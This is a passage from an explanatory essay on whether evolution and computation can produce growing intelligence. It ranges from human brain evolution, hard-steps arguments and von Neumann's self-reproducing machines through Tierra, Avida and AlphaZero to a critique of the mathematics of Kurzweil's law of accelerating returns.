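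Gingerich estimated that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, which is almost exactly the rate biologists measure for traits in living species. Most of these changes must have cancelled out, or brains would have grown enormously within a few thousand years. This suggests that brains grew quickly when more of the changes went in the same direction, and that this didn't require an unusually fast kind of evolution.

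### What changed besides size

Elephants and whales have larger brains than people, so volume alone can't explain human abilities. Biologists often compare the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. By this measure, the human brain is seven times as large as expected for a mammal and three times as large as expected for a primate, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*. But capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas on this measure, even though gorillas do better on tests of cognitive ability.

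The number of neurons may be a better guide to intelligence than brain size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimate it by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. They found about 86 billion neurons in a human brain and 257 billion in an African elephant's. Nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Its cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in a human's. Primates pack neurons more tightly than most mammals do, and the human brain has about as many as one would expect in a primate brain of its size.

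The human brain also develops differently from a chimpanzee's. A human brain is about 400 ml at birth and then grows by about 950 ml, while a chimpanzee's is 145 ml at birth and grows by about 240 ml. Much of the human growth comes during the first two years, in a spurt that chimpanzees don't have. Most of a child's brain growth therefore happens while the child is listening to people and watching what they do.

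Learning from others lets a useful discovery outlive its discoverer and spread without genetic change. Other animals also learn from each other, and crows pass on ways of using tools, but people accumulate far more knowledge. Language helps because it lets people learn about things they have never seen. In the tens of thousands of years since the late Palaeolithic, people have gone from stone tools to computers while their brains have shrunk slightly, so the gain in what they can do can't have come from larger brains.

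### Kurzweil's claims about genes and thumbs

Kurzweil wrote in his 2006 reply to Kelly that only a few small genetic changes, amounting to a few tens of thousands of bytes, distinguish people from their primate ancestors. He listed a bigger skull, a larger cerebral cortex and a workable opposable thumb. He didn't explain there how he got the number, but a simple calculation gives a similar one. If the human and chimpanzee lines split 6.5 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 260,000 generations. If selection adds at most 1 bit per generation, the total is at most 260,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes.

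The date of the split hardly affects the result. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) puts the split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, and *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* puts it at about 7 million. Across that range, the result is 27 to 35 kilobytes.

The assumed rate affects the result far more. Kimura's 0.29 bits per generation gives 9 kilobytes. The ceiling Hledík and colleagues derived is 1 bit per generation multiplied by the population size, so an effective population of 10,000 allows about 325 megabytes, or two-fifths of the genome. Because its results range so widely, the method doesn't support any particular figure in between. The calculation also covers everything selection did in that time, including changes to the immune system, the gut and the hips, so it doesn't estimate the information needed to change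 the brain alone.

Measured differences between the genomes are much larger. *MUMmer4*, a paper on software for comparing genomes, matched 2.78 billion letters between human and chimpanzee and found that 1.93 per cent of them, about 54 million, differed. The original chimpanzee genome paper found 1.23 per cent. If half of the 54 million changes happened in the human lineage, they come to nearly 7 megabytes at 2 bits per letter, about 200 times the 32 kilobytes. This leaves out DNA that doesn't match up at all. Yoo and colleagues compared complete genomes from six other ape species with the human one. They found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in another, partly because repetitive DNA is hard to align.

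Kurzweil was counting only changes that matter, so none of this refutes him. Most differences between the genomes probably have no effect, and nobody knows how many do. Counting letters can also overstate the amount of new information. Duplicating a stretch of 100,000 letters adds 100,000 letters to the genome, but a dozen bytes are enough to record where the stretch began and ended and where the copy went. Several human genes that Yoo and colleagues link to the evolution of the frontal cortex, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, arose through duplication.

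Small changes can have large effects on the brain because the cells that produce neurons multiply by dividing. Two extra rounds of division would give four times as many cells, and an adult human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's. Kurzweil may therefore be right that little genetic change was needed, though there is no good evidence for his number.

His claim about chimpanzees is weaker. He wrote that they fall just short of understanding their own intelligence because they lack the prerequisites for technology, and that the pivot point of a chimpanzee's thumb makes it hard to handle things. But chimpanzees fish for termites with stems and crack nuts with stones. A captive crow called Betty, without hands or any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Octopuses also use tools.

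*Homo floresiensis* is better evidence for Kurzweil's view, because it made sophisticated tools with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. A good hand may well be necessary for advanced technology, but crows, elephants and octopuses can all grip things, and none has gone beyond simple tools. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) reports that anthropologists have struggled to find any single uniquely human trait that explains human technology.

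### From evolution to machine intelligence

Human intelligence is the strongest case for the possibility claim, and some philosophers and technologists have used it to argue that people can build intelligence too. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do that, people can produce it in machines before long. He thinks people should be able to do it much faster because they have intelligence and forethought, which evolution lacked. He notes that opponents can reply that evolution needed a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

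*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) considers whether human intelligence evolved by luck. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets that have life, anyone able to think about the question would live on a planet where it had evolved. The same would be true if intelligence evolved on most such planets. On its face, then, we can't infer from the fact that people evolved whether intelligence is easy or nearly impossible to evolve. This is called an observation selection effect.

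Whether the objection succeeds depends on what one can infer from one's own existence, which is unsettled. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people exist or a thousand. Under the self-sampling assumption, someone who knows only that they exist should think both outcomes are equally likely, since there would be people either way. Under the self-indication assumption, they should think the thousand-person outcome is a hundred times as likely, because it has a hundred times as many people they could be.

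The self-indication assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, because a universe where it evolves more often contains more observers. But by the same reasoning, anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like them exist must become certain that they do, which is a strong conclusion to draw from merely existing. Under the self-sampling assumption, the selection effect remains, so the argument needs evidence beyond what observers would be bound to see however hard intelligence is to evolve.

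### Intelligence in other animals

Clever animals outside the human line provide evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Observers must find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they need not find it in other animals. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants are also clever, and their lines split from the human line about 300 million and 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom argue that these cases count against the idea that getting from the first nervous systems to fairly complex brains was extremely hard.

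Work on embryos supports this for birds and mammals. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, tracked when and where sensory circuits form in the pallium of chicks, geckos and mice. The pallium is the part of the forebrain that includes the cerebral cortex in mammals. Neurons that do similar jobs in birds and mammals formed at different times and in different regions, which suggests that the two groups evolved these circuits separately. In the same journal, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that birds, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neuron, but that their excitatory neurons have diverged outside the hippocampal region. Inhibitory neurons dampen the activity of other cells. The similar circuits in birds and mammals therefore seem to be made partly of inherited components.

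Because of those shared components, luck may still have played a part. Eyes evolved many times, but always with the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which a common ancestor already had. The worm-like ancestor of octopuses and people may likewise have had some rare feature that made large brains possible later. It might also be impossible to extend the design of a crow's or octopus's brain to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can't easily be extended to other tasks.

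Only one surviving species has human-level intelligence. This could be because the last increase in intelligence needed to reach that level is hard to evolve, or because the first species to reach it prevents others from doing so by taking over their habitats or driving them to extinction. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*, a speculative paper, reports that brain size relative to body size rose in parrots, crows and dolphins about 20 million years before it did in humans. If so, a large brain relative to body size is not enough to start a feedback loop like the one proposed for hominins.

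### The dispute over hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than the lifetime of a star. People appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years, and Carter saw no reason why the time evolution needs should be close to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, people should have found themselves on a younger planet. If it usually took far longer, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would tend to do so late. He thought it takes so long because it requires one or more hard steps, each of which would on average take longer than the time available on the planet.

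The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. According to later estimates, life on Earth has only about another billion years left, so people arrived about 80 per cent of the way through the time available. Among planets that complete all the steps in time, the share that finish as early as Earth did is therefore 0.8ⁿ. That is 80 per cent for one step, 21 per cent for seven and about one in five billion for a hundred, so Earth's history can't have required nearly that many.

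Hard steps also tend to be spread fairly evenly over the time available, however difficult each one is. Someone who has an hour to pick several locks will usually run out of time, but in the rare successes the hardest locks take about equally long. If the steps lie hundreds of millions of years apart, two are very unlikely to have happened in the roughly six million years since the split from chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one did, so on this model the change from ape to human may have needed one very unlikely step but not several.

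Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates, which are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the gaps differ by a factor of two or three, roughly as Carter's model predicts. But the steps are thought unlikely mainly because each seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues give other explanations for that.

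An evolutionary step may seem to have happened only once because the other species that made it went extinct. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done much the same around 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that it had happened twice. Or the first species to make a step may leave no opportunity for others to make it, as humans may have done to the Neanderthals.

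They also explain why people arrived late without appealing to luck. If animals needed more oxygen than the early atmosphere held, they could not have evolved until enough had built up, and people could not have appeared until late in the planet's history. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter.

*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* finds the older model attractive partly because it explains why nobody has seen signs of intelligent life elsewhere. That is weak support, since astronomers have searched only a very small part of the sky and of the possible signals. Five events on one planet are also too few to show whether intelligence depended on luck or on waiting, because we would expect it to arrive late in either case.

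The selection effect makes the case for machine intelligence weaker than Chalmers's two premises suggest, but does not defeat it. Shulman and Bostrom judge that the self-indication assumption supports the case strongly and the self-sampling assumption perhaps moderately. Even if evolution could find intelligence without extraordinary luck, engineers who copied its method would need a great deal of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest computer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of what evolution did, since it mostly selected for things other than intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but could not say which.

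## Evolution and learning inside computers

An old objection to the idea that computers could repeat part of what evolution did is that a machine can give out only what someone put in. Ada Lovelace raised it in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform, but could not originate anything. If that is true of every machine, no program can become more intelligent than its programmer made it.

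### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on a version of this problem in lectures to a few friends in Princeton in June 1948 and at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Arthur Burks edited the Illinois lectures after von Neumann's death for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann began with two seemingly obvious but contradictory statements. The first was that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because it apparently needs a complete description of the product as well as rules for carrying it out, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. The second was that living things have descended from far simpler ones. By "complication" he meant how difficult and involved an object's operations are, which is closer to functional information than to the number of parts.

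His answer was an imaginary machine that floats among loose parts such as girders, switches, muscles and welding devices. It has three units and a chain that carries a coded description. Unit A reads a description of any machine and builds that machine. Unit B copies descriptions without interpreting them. Unit C switches the other two on and off. C first has B copy the description, then has A build the machine from one copy, and finally attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases them. If the chain describes A, B and C, the new machine is a copy of the original with its own description, and it can reproduce in the same way.

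The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as a pattern to copy. If it only followed instructions, the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, without end. Because B copies the chain without interpreting it, the chain needs to describe only the three units. Living cells turned out to use DNA in the same two ways, copying it when they divide and reading it to make proteins. Nobody knew DNA's structure until 1953.

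The chain can also describe an extra device, D, which the machine then builds along with a copy of itself. A random change to the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile, but a change to the description of D produces offspring that carry a different device and pass it on. The machines therefore have variation and inheritance, and if some devices help them survive, they have selection too.

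Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain size can only build machines less complicated than themselves. Above that size, they can build more complicated ones, and the process can become explosive. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* argues that he was looking for the minimum complexity that natural selection requires, and that he considered self-copying alone trivial because even crystals do it.

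Von Neumann's construction shows that a maker of fixed size can build things much larger than itself, but it proves less than his conclusion suggests. He conceded that the description is as complex as the machine it describes, which leaves open where better descriptions come from. Random changes and selection might supply them, but he never showed that a population of such machines would progress. In a manuscript he began in 1952, he promised definite answers to his questions about construction and reproduction. He was more cautious about evolution from simpler to more complicated machines, because he had no clear definition of efficiency.

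### What a program can produce by itself

Lovelace's objection has an exact form, and it is true. It uses description length, here the number of bits in the shortest program that prints a text x, which is called the Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the limit for a program f that turns x into f(x):

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Running the shortest program for x and then running f on the result reproduces the output. The constant c covers the few instructions that join the two and does not depend on x. The same limit applies to a simulated world with fixed rules. The starting state, the rules and the number t are enough to rebuild its state after t steps, and t takes roughly log₂ t bits to write down. A trillion steps therefore add about 40 bits.

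This limit applies only to the length of descriptions, which is a poor guide to what the output can do, since pure noise has the longest descriptions. Random numbers and observations also count as input under the limit, so a program with access to them can gain information as it runs. A program that tosses coins can gain a bit with each toss, and one that plays games against people can learn from how they play. Selection can then keep whatever is useful, as it does in genomes.

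A long computation can turn a short description into something nobody knew, even without any input. A short program can find the best move in every chess ending with seven pieces or fewer by working backwards from the checkmates, and the results fill terabytes. Earlier tables of this kind, for five pieces, showed that two bishops usually beat a lone knight, an ending experts had thought was a draw.

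The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this contribution of running time, called logical depth. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he defines an object as d-deep, with s bits of significance, if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. Roughly, no short program can produce a deep object quickly. A row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it at once. A random string is also shallow, because a program that lists its letters is fast and can't be shortened. The chess tables are probably deep, though nobody has proved that they can't be generated more quickly.

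According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), Bennett thinks the most probable explanation for a sequence like that of natural DNA is an extremely long evolution. He also imagines replacing every accident in Earth's history with numbers that seem random but come from a short, fixed program. Living things would then have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but about as much depth as now. Judged by depth, evolution could have achieved most of its results inside a closed computer.

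Bennett's slow growth law states that a fast process is unlikely to turn shallow objects into deep ones. *Organized Complexity* (2016) takes this to mean that biological, cultural and technological evolution cannot create innovative structures quickly. The law does not rule out Kurzweil's "hyper drive", however, because it counts computing steps, and a faster computer gets through the same steps in less time. It also applies only to processes that start from something shallow. Sterile broth will not turn into bacteria overnight, but it will fill with them if someone adds a single cell, because copying a deep object is easy.

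Finzi and colleagues measure something else, which is how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Their observer looks for a program that runs within a time limit T and makes the following total as small as possible:

length of the program + bits needed to record the data with the program's help

The data's epiplexity is the length of the best program, and the remaining bits are the part that still looks random. Random letters have almost no epiplexity because no program helps record them, and a repeated pattern has little because a tiny program can generate it.

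Finzi and colleagues show with cellular automata that computation alone can raise epiplexity. Each automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied one of three equally short rules 48 times, and trained language models to predict the result. The models learned rule 15, which gives every cell the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's state, almost at once. They made no progress on rule 30, because the result looked random. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly as they got more computing power, which means there was a lot of structure to learn.

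Epiplexity depends on the observer, and the structure it measures need not be useful for anything in particular. The simpler way of estimating it, from how a neural network's errors fall during training, isn't rigorous. But epiplexity explains how a program can produce something worth learning from without exceeding the limit on description length.

### Programs that outplay their makers

Games were the first test of the objection, because the score shows whether a program plays better than its programmer. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) suggested that a chess machine might well defeat the person who programmed it. In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued in *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* that it could. He argued that the designer need not supply good moves, because random variation and a way of selecting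 what wins would be enough, as they had been in evolution.

Arthur Samuel of IBM built a program that did this at draughts and described it in 1959. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up features such as the number of pieces, each with its own weight. It then adjusted the weights so that a position's initial score came closer to the score it got after looking ahead. The program played against a second copy whose weights stayed fixed during play, and when the learning copy won, its weights were transferred to the other. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play such a program could beat the person who wrote it.

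Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used game-playing machines as a warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He explained that a machine cannot work through every possible sequence of moves in a game as complicated as draughts, so it relies on incomplete judgements of a position, as human experts do. He thought that such machines, as they learned, might act in ways their makers could not foresee. Samuel replied the same year that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction.

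Samuel agreed with Lovelace, even though his program could beat him. He was right in terms of description length, since the program, its starting weights and the record of its games were enough to rebuild everything it learned. But he could not have written down the learned weights himself, and they were better than his judgement for winning at draughts. He had also given the program a great deal, including the list of features, which may have limited how much it could improve. The program won a well-publicized game against a strong amateur in 1962, but in 1966 it lost all eight games it played against two contenders for the world championship.

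AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, began with much less. Silver and colleagues (2018) gave it the rules of chess, a search method and a neural network with random settings. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search uses both to look ahead and choose better moves. AlphaZero plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. As the network improves, the search chooses better moves, which gives the network better games to learn from. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6.

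Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. Its network takes up megabytes and plays better than any person, yet the rules and the learning method that produced it are short. They answer that the rules and method are equivalent to the trained network only for someone who can do the thousands of hours of computing needed to produce it. The gain came from computing time and from the rules, which decide every game without a human judge. Each network also helped to make the next one, but this feedback didn't make AlphaZero's improvement accelerate. It improved fastest at the start of training and then levelled off.

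### Tierra, Avida and self-copying code

A chess program can't change what counts as winning. To get closer to natural selection, researchers have built simulated worlds in which programs compete to copy themselves. Nils Aall Barricelli tried this on the Princeton computer in 1953, and *From Idea to Reality* includes his experiments among the pioneering work on software evolution.

The best-known of these worlds is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray started in 1990 at the University of Delaware. He wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and released it into the memory of a simulated computer. Random errors altered the copies. When the memory filled, the system deleted programs, starting with the oldest and those that made the most mistakes. Ray set no goal, so a program succeeded only by leaving copies.

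Shorter programs take less time to copy. Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, reported that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. A few grew much larger, one to over 23,000 instructions, but they soon died out.

Parasites also appeared, with about 45 instructions and no copying routine. A program in Tierra finds a routine by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern of instructions, so a parasite could find and run a neighbour's copying routine. Some hosts then became immune. Others became what Ray (1995) calls hyper-parasites, which made parasites copy them instead. Later, some programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats exploited those groups. None of this was in the original program. The gain came from each program's environment, which consisted of the other programs and kept changing as they evolved.

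Still, the individual programs mostly became simpler, much like the parasites in nature that lost genes their hosts made unnecessary. Ray had aimed for a digital parallel to the Cambrian explosion, the period when most of the main groups of animals appeared, according to James Madison University's summary *Tierra*. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he reasoned that because instruction sets like Tierra's can carry out any computation, evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity. His argument shows that complex programs can exist in Tierra, but not that evolution will produce them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) weakens it further by constructing a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation but can't sustain nontrivial self-replication.

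Avida, a later system, gives programs extra computing time for doing something besides copying themselves. Richard Lenski, who also runs the bacterial experiment, used it with Ofria and colleagues to study how a complicated ability evolves (*The evolutionary origin of complex features*, 2003). The ancestral program had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Programs earned extra time by performing any of nine logic functions on pairs of 32-digit binary numbers. The hardest, EQU, marks the positions where two numbers have the same digit. NAND was the only logical operation available, and EQU takes at least five NANDs. The rewards grew with difficulty, from doubling a program's speed for the simplest functions to multiplying it by 32 for EQU.

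| Simpler functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 50 | 23 |
| Six or seven | 360 | 124 |
| None | 50 | 0 |

Evolution therefore needed rewards for simpler functions on the way to EQU, but no single one of those rewards was essential. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions. With 26 kinds of instruction, a random string of that length would match it about once in 8 × 10²⁶ tries. Other programs also perform EQU, so the true odds are better, but random guessing would still be very unlikely to find one.

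In one successful population that Lenski and colleagues studied in detail, EQU appeared at the 111th step in the winning line of descent, counting only generations in which a program differed from its parent. The new ability depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, 22 of which were also needed for simpler functions. The mutation one step earlier had destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half, and only two individuals ever carried it. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that could perform EQU, it lost that ability. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation in the step just before it.

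The researchers chose rewards that helped EQU evolve, as someone chose heads for the coins, and the last row of the table shows how much that choice mattered. But the rewards specify only which answers are correct. Programs still had to evolve a way to compute them, and different populations found different ways. In Avida, a program that performs EQU gets its extra computing time from a shared supply, so it reproduces faster than its rivals without making the whole population evolve faster.

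Tierra and Avida both began with a self-copying program written by a person. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random code. In its main experiment, 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each met in random pairs. The computer joined the two programs, ran them as one, and then separated them. While running, they could overwrite each other or themselves. The researchers did not reward any behaviour. In about 40 per cent of runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over. This happened even when the researchers added no random mutations.

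The soup starts with about 8 million random bytes, and the shortest way to describe them is to list them all. Once copies of a few programs fill the soup, a much shorter description is enough, so description length falls just as the first useful ability appears.

It is less clear how surprising the result is. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* notes that John Koza had earlier found self-copying programs by random search. *BFF* (2026), a later paper on the 2024 system, thanks Vassilis Papadopoulos for raising the issue that chance finds self-replicators quickly. If chance alone is enough, the interactions between programs may matter less than they seemed. The choice of programming language also matters. In one very simple language, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw self-copying programs arise, although they could write one by hand. Von Neumann's guess of millions of parts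 was far too high for this kind of copying, but these programs are much simpler than his machine, which could build anything.

### Why artificial worlds stall

Tierra and Avida both produced a burst of new forms, then few after that. Researchers have not agreed that any artificial world has achieved open-ended evolution, which would keep producing new and more complex forms.

Part of the difficulty is measuring it. In the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed counting how many components of a world, such as genes or species, last longer than they would without selection. With Emile Snyder they found in 1998 that this count kept growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial worlds they tested. However, persistence doesn't show that anything has become more capable, and a measure that counted only novelty would give a stream of random numbers the highest score. Hughes and colleagues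 (2024) therefore call a system open-ended only if its output keeps surprising an observer and the observer can predict that output better after studying more of its history. Random numbers fail the second requirement. Whether a system qualifies still depends on the observer, as epiplexity does.

The simplest explanation for the stalling is that the worlds run out of problems. Avida rewarded nine functions, and once a program performed all of them, there was no harder task left. Tierra had no such limit, but short programs copied faster, so any extra ability had to bring enough benefit to make up for the length it added.

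Another explanation is that rewards can lead in the wrong direction. Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze with many dead ends. When they selected robots that finished near the exit, only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze, because some dead ends came close to the exit. When they selected robots that reached places earlier robots had not, 39 of 40 runs solved it. Avida's rewards happened to form a useful series of steps, but nobody knows how to design such a series for an ability that has never existed.

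A possible remedy is to let the problems evolve as well. Wang and colleagues (2019) did this with POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers. It keeps a new course only if the current walkers find it neither too easy nor too hard, and it lets walkers move from one course to another. Some walkers mastered courses that the researchers could not solve by training walkers on those courses directly. But POET built its courses from a few kinds of obstacle, which limited their variety.

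Artificial worlds may also be too small. The Avida populations had 3,600 members, while the Earth has roughly 10³⁰ bacteria and has had billions of years of evolution. More computing power would help if size were the main problem, but not if the world had nothing more to reward.

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) argues that a world's complexity can't keep growing steadily if some general method can predict which of its states will be well adapted. With unlimited memory, Tierra's instruction set is already powerful enough to rule out such a method, so this condition doesn't explain why Tierra stalled.

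Some language models now train on exercises they write themselves. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model invent small programming problems and solve them, while an ordinary program ran the code to check the answers. The model received the highest rewards for inventing problems that it could solve only occasionally, much as POET keeps courses of medium difficulty. Its scores in programming and mathematics rose without any problems written by people, though it had already learned from a vast amount of human text.

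*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that such a loop keeps improving only if the material the model makes for itself contains more and more that it can learn. The paper measures this with epiplexity, because what a model can learn depends on its size and how long it can compute. Exercises that the model has already mastered or that look random to it add nothing. This gives one explanation for both AlphaZero's success and Tierra's stalling, since a stronger opponent creates new problems in chess, while a shorter program in Tierra mostly doesn't. Epiplexity is hard to use for forecasting, however, because estimating it requires training a model on the material first.

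## Technological progress and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Engineers routinely design better chips using software that runs on the previous generation. This gives technology a feedback loop that the artificial worlds lacked; the programs in Tierra, for example, never improved the computer they ran on. Kurzweil based his forecasts on this loop.

### The law as Kurzweil states it

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage produces more capable methods for the next stage to use, so returns such as speed or value for money grow exponentially. As a technology such as computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, and Kurzweil argues that this makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow exponentially. He calls this double exponential growth.

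No single technology can sustain accelerating growth. Each approach, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then little as it nears its limits. Growth continues because a new paradigm takes over. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from across the twentieth century, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of these paradigms, and he expected it to end by 2019.

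The law has had some success. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil recalls that biochemists in 1990 doubted that anyone could sequence the human genome in fifteen years, because a year's work had covered only a ten-thousandth of it. The project finished slightly early. He also claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Steady doubling gives closer to 15,000. This broader claim is much harder to test because there is no unit for measuring progress as a whole.

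### The model behind the law

Kurzweil's model begins with two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He first assumes that power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He then assumes that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, because engineers use computers to design better ones:

dW/dt = c₂V

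Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so both knowledge and computing power grow exponentially.

To get more than that, Kurzweil adds money. He assumes that N, the amount people spend on computing, grows exponentially, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending and computing power together:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to spending, N. Since N grows exponentially, this rate does too, and knowledge grows doubly exponentially. Suppose spending doubles every ten years and computing power is doubling every four years. After a decade, computing power will be doubling every two years, and after another decade, every year.

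The solution in the 2001 essay is wrong. Its final formula amounts to a constant raised to a multiple of t², so the growth rate rises linearly rather than exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, gives the correct solution.

The second exponential comes entirely from the assumption about spending. Kurzweil writes that people spend more because computers have improved, but in his equations spending depends only on the date. If spending rose in proportion to computing power, the model would produce a singularity, as the last row of this table shows.

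| What drives the growth of knowledge | Equation (a and c are constants) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| People working at a steady pace | dW/dt = a | Linear |
| Computers, with fixed spending | dW/dt = aW | Exponential |
| Computers, with spending that grows exponentially by itself | dW/dt = aeᶜᵗW | Doubly exponential |
| Computers, with spending proportional to computing power | dW/dt = aW² | Singular |

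The appendix shows that W becomes infinite at a finite date in any equation where its growth rate is proportional to a power of W above 1. Kurzweil rejects such equations because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a finite world and thinks the data fit a double exponential.

Kurzweil's first assumption, that computing power is proportional to knowledge, also matters. He calls it conservative, since inventions usually multiply one another's effects. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) assumed instead that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = eᵂ. People who add to knowledge at a steady pace, without any help from computers, then produce exponential growth in computing power. A steady doubling like Moore's law is therefore not evidence that better computers speed up the growth of knowledge.

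Kurzweil's own figures also fit his third assumption badly. He writes that the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars a year in revenue, and that research budgets grew comparably. In his model, a thousand times the spending should mean a thousand times the growth rate. But the doubling time fell from three years to one, so the growth rate only tripled. Each dollar must have bought far less improvement than before, which the model doesn't allow for.

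### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil thinks the acceleration goes back to the origin of life. His main evidence is a chart in *The Six Epochs* called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots events such as the Cambrian explosion, the invention of writing and the industrial revolution. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it was until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The points lie close to a straight line. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells at one end, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web at the other.

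Kelly had this chart in mind when he objected in *The Technium* that the singularity always seems to be "now". The line implies that the wait after an event is roughly proportional to how long ago the event happened, so the wait shrinks to nothing at the date of the chart. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have put the singularity in 1800. The blogger Kevin Drum had already extended the line in the *Washington Monthly* in 2005. Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years earlier, and continuing it to the month before Drum wrote implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart.

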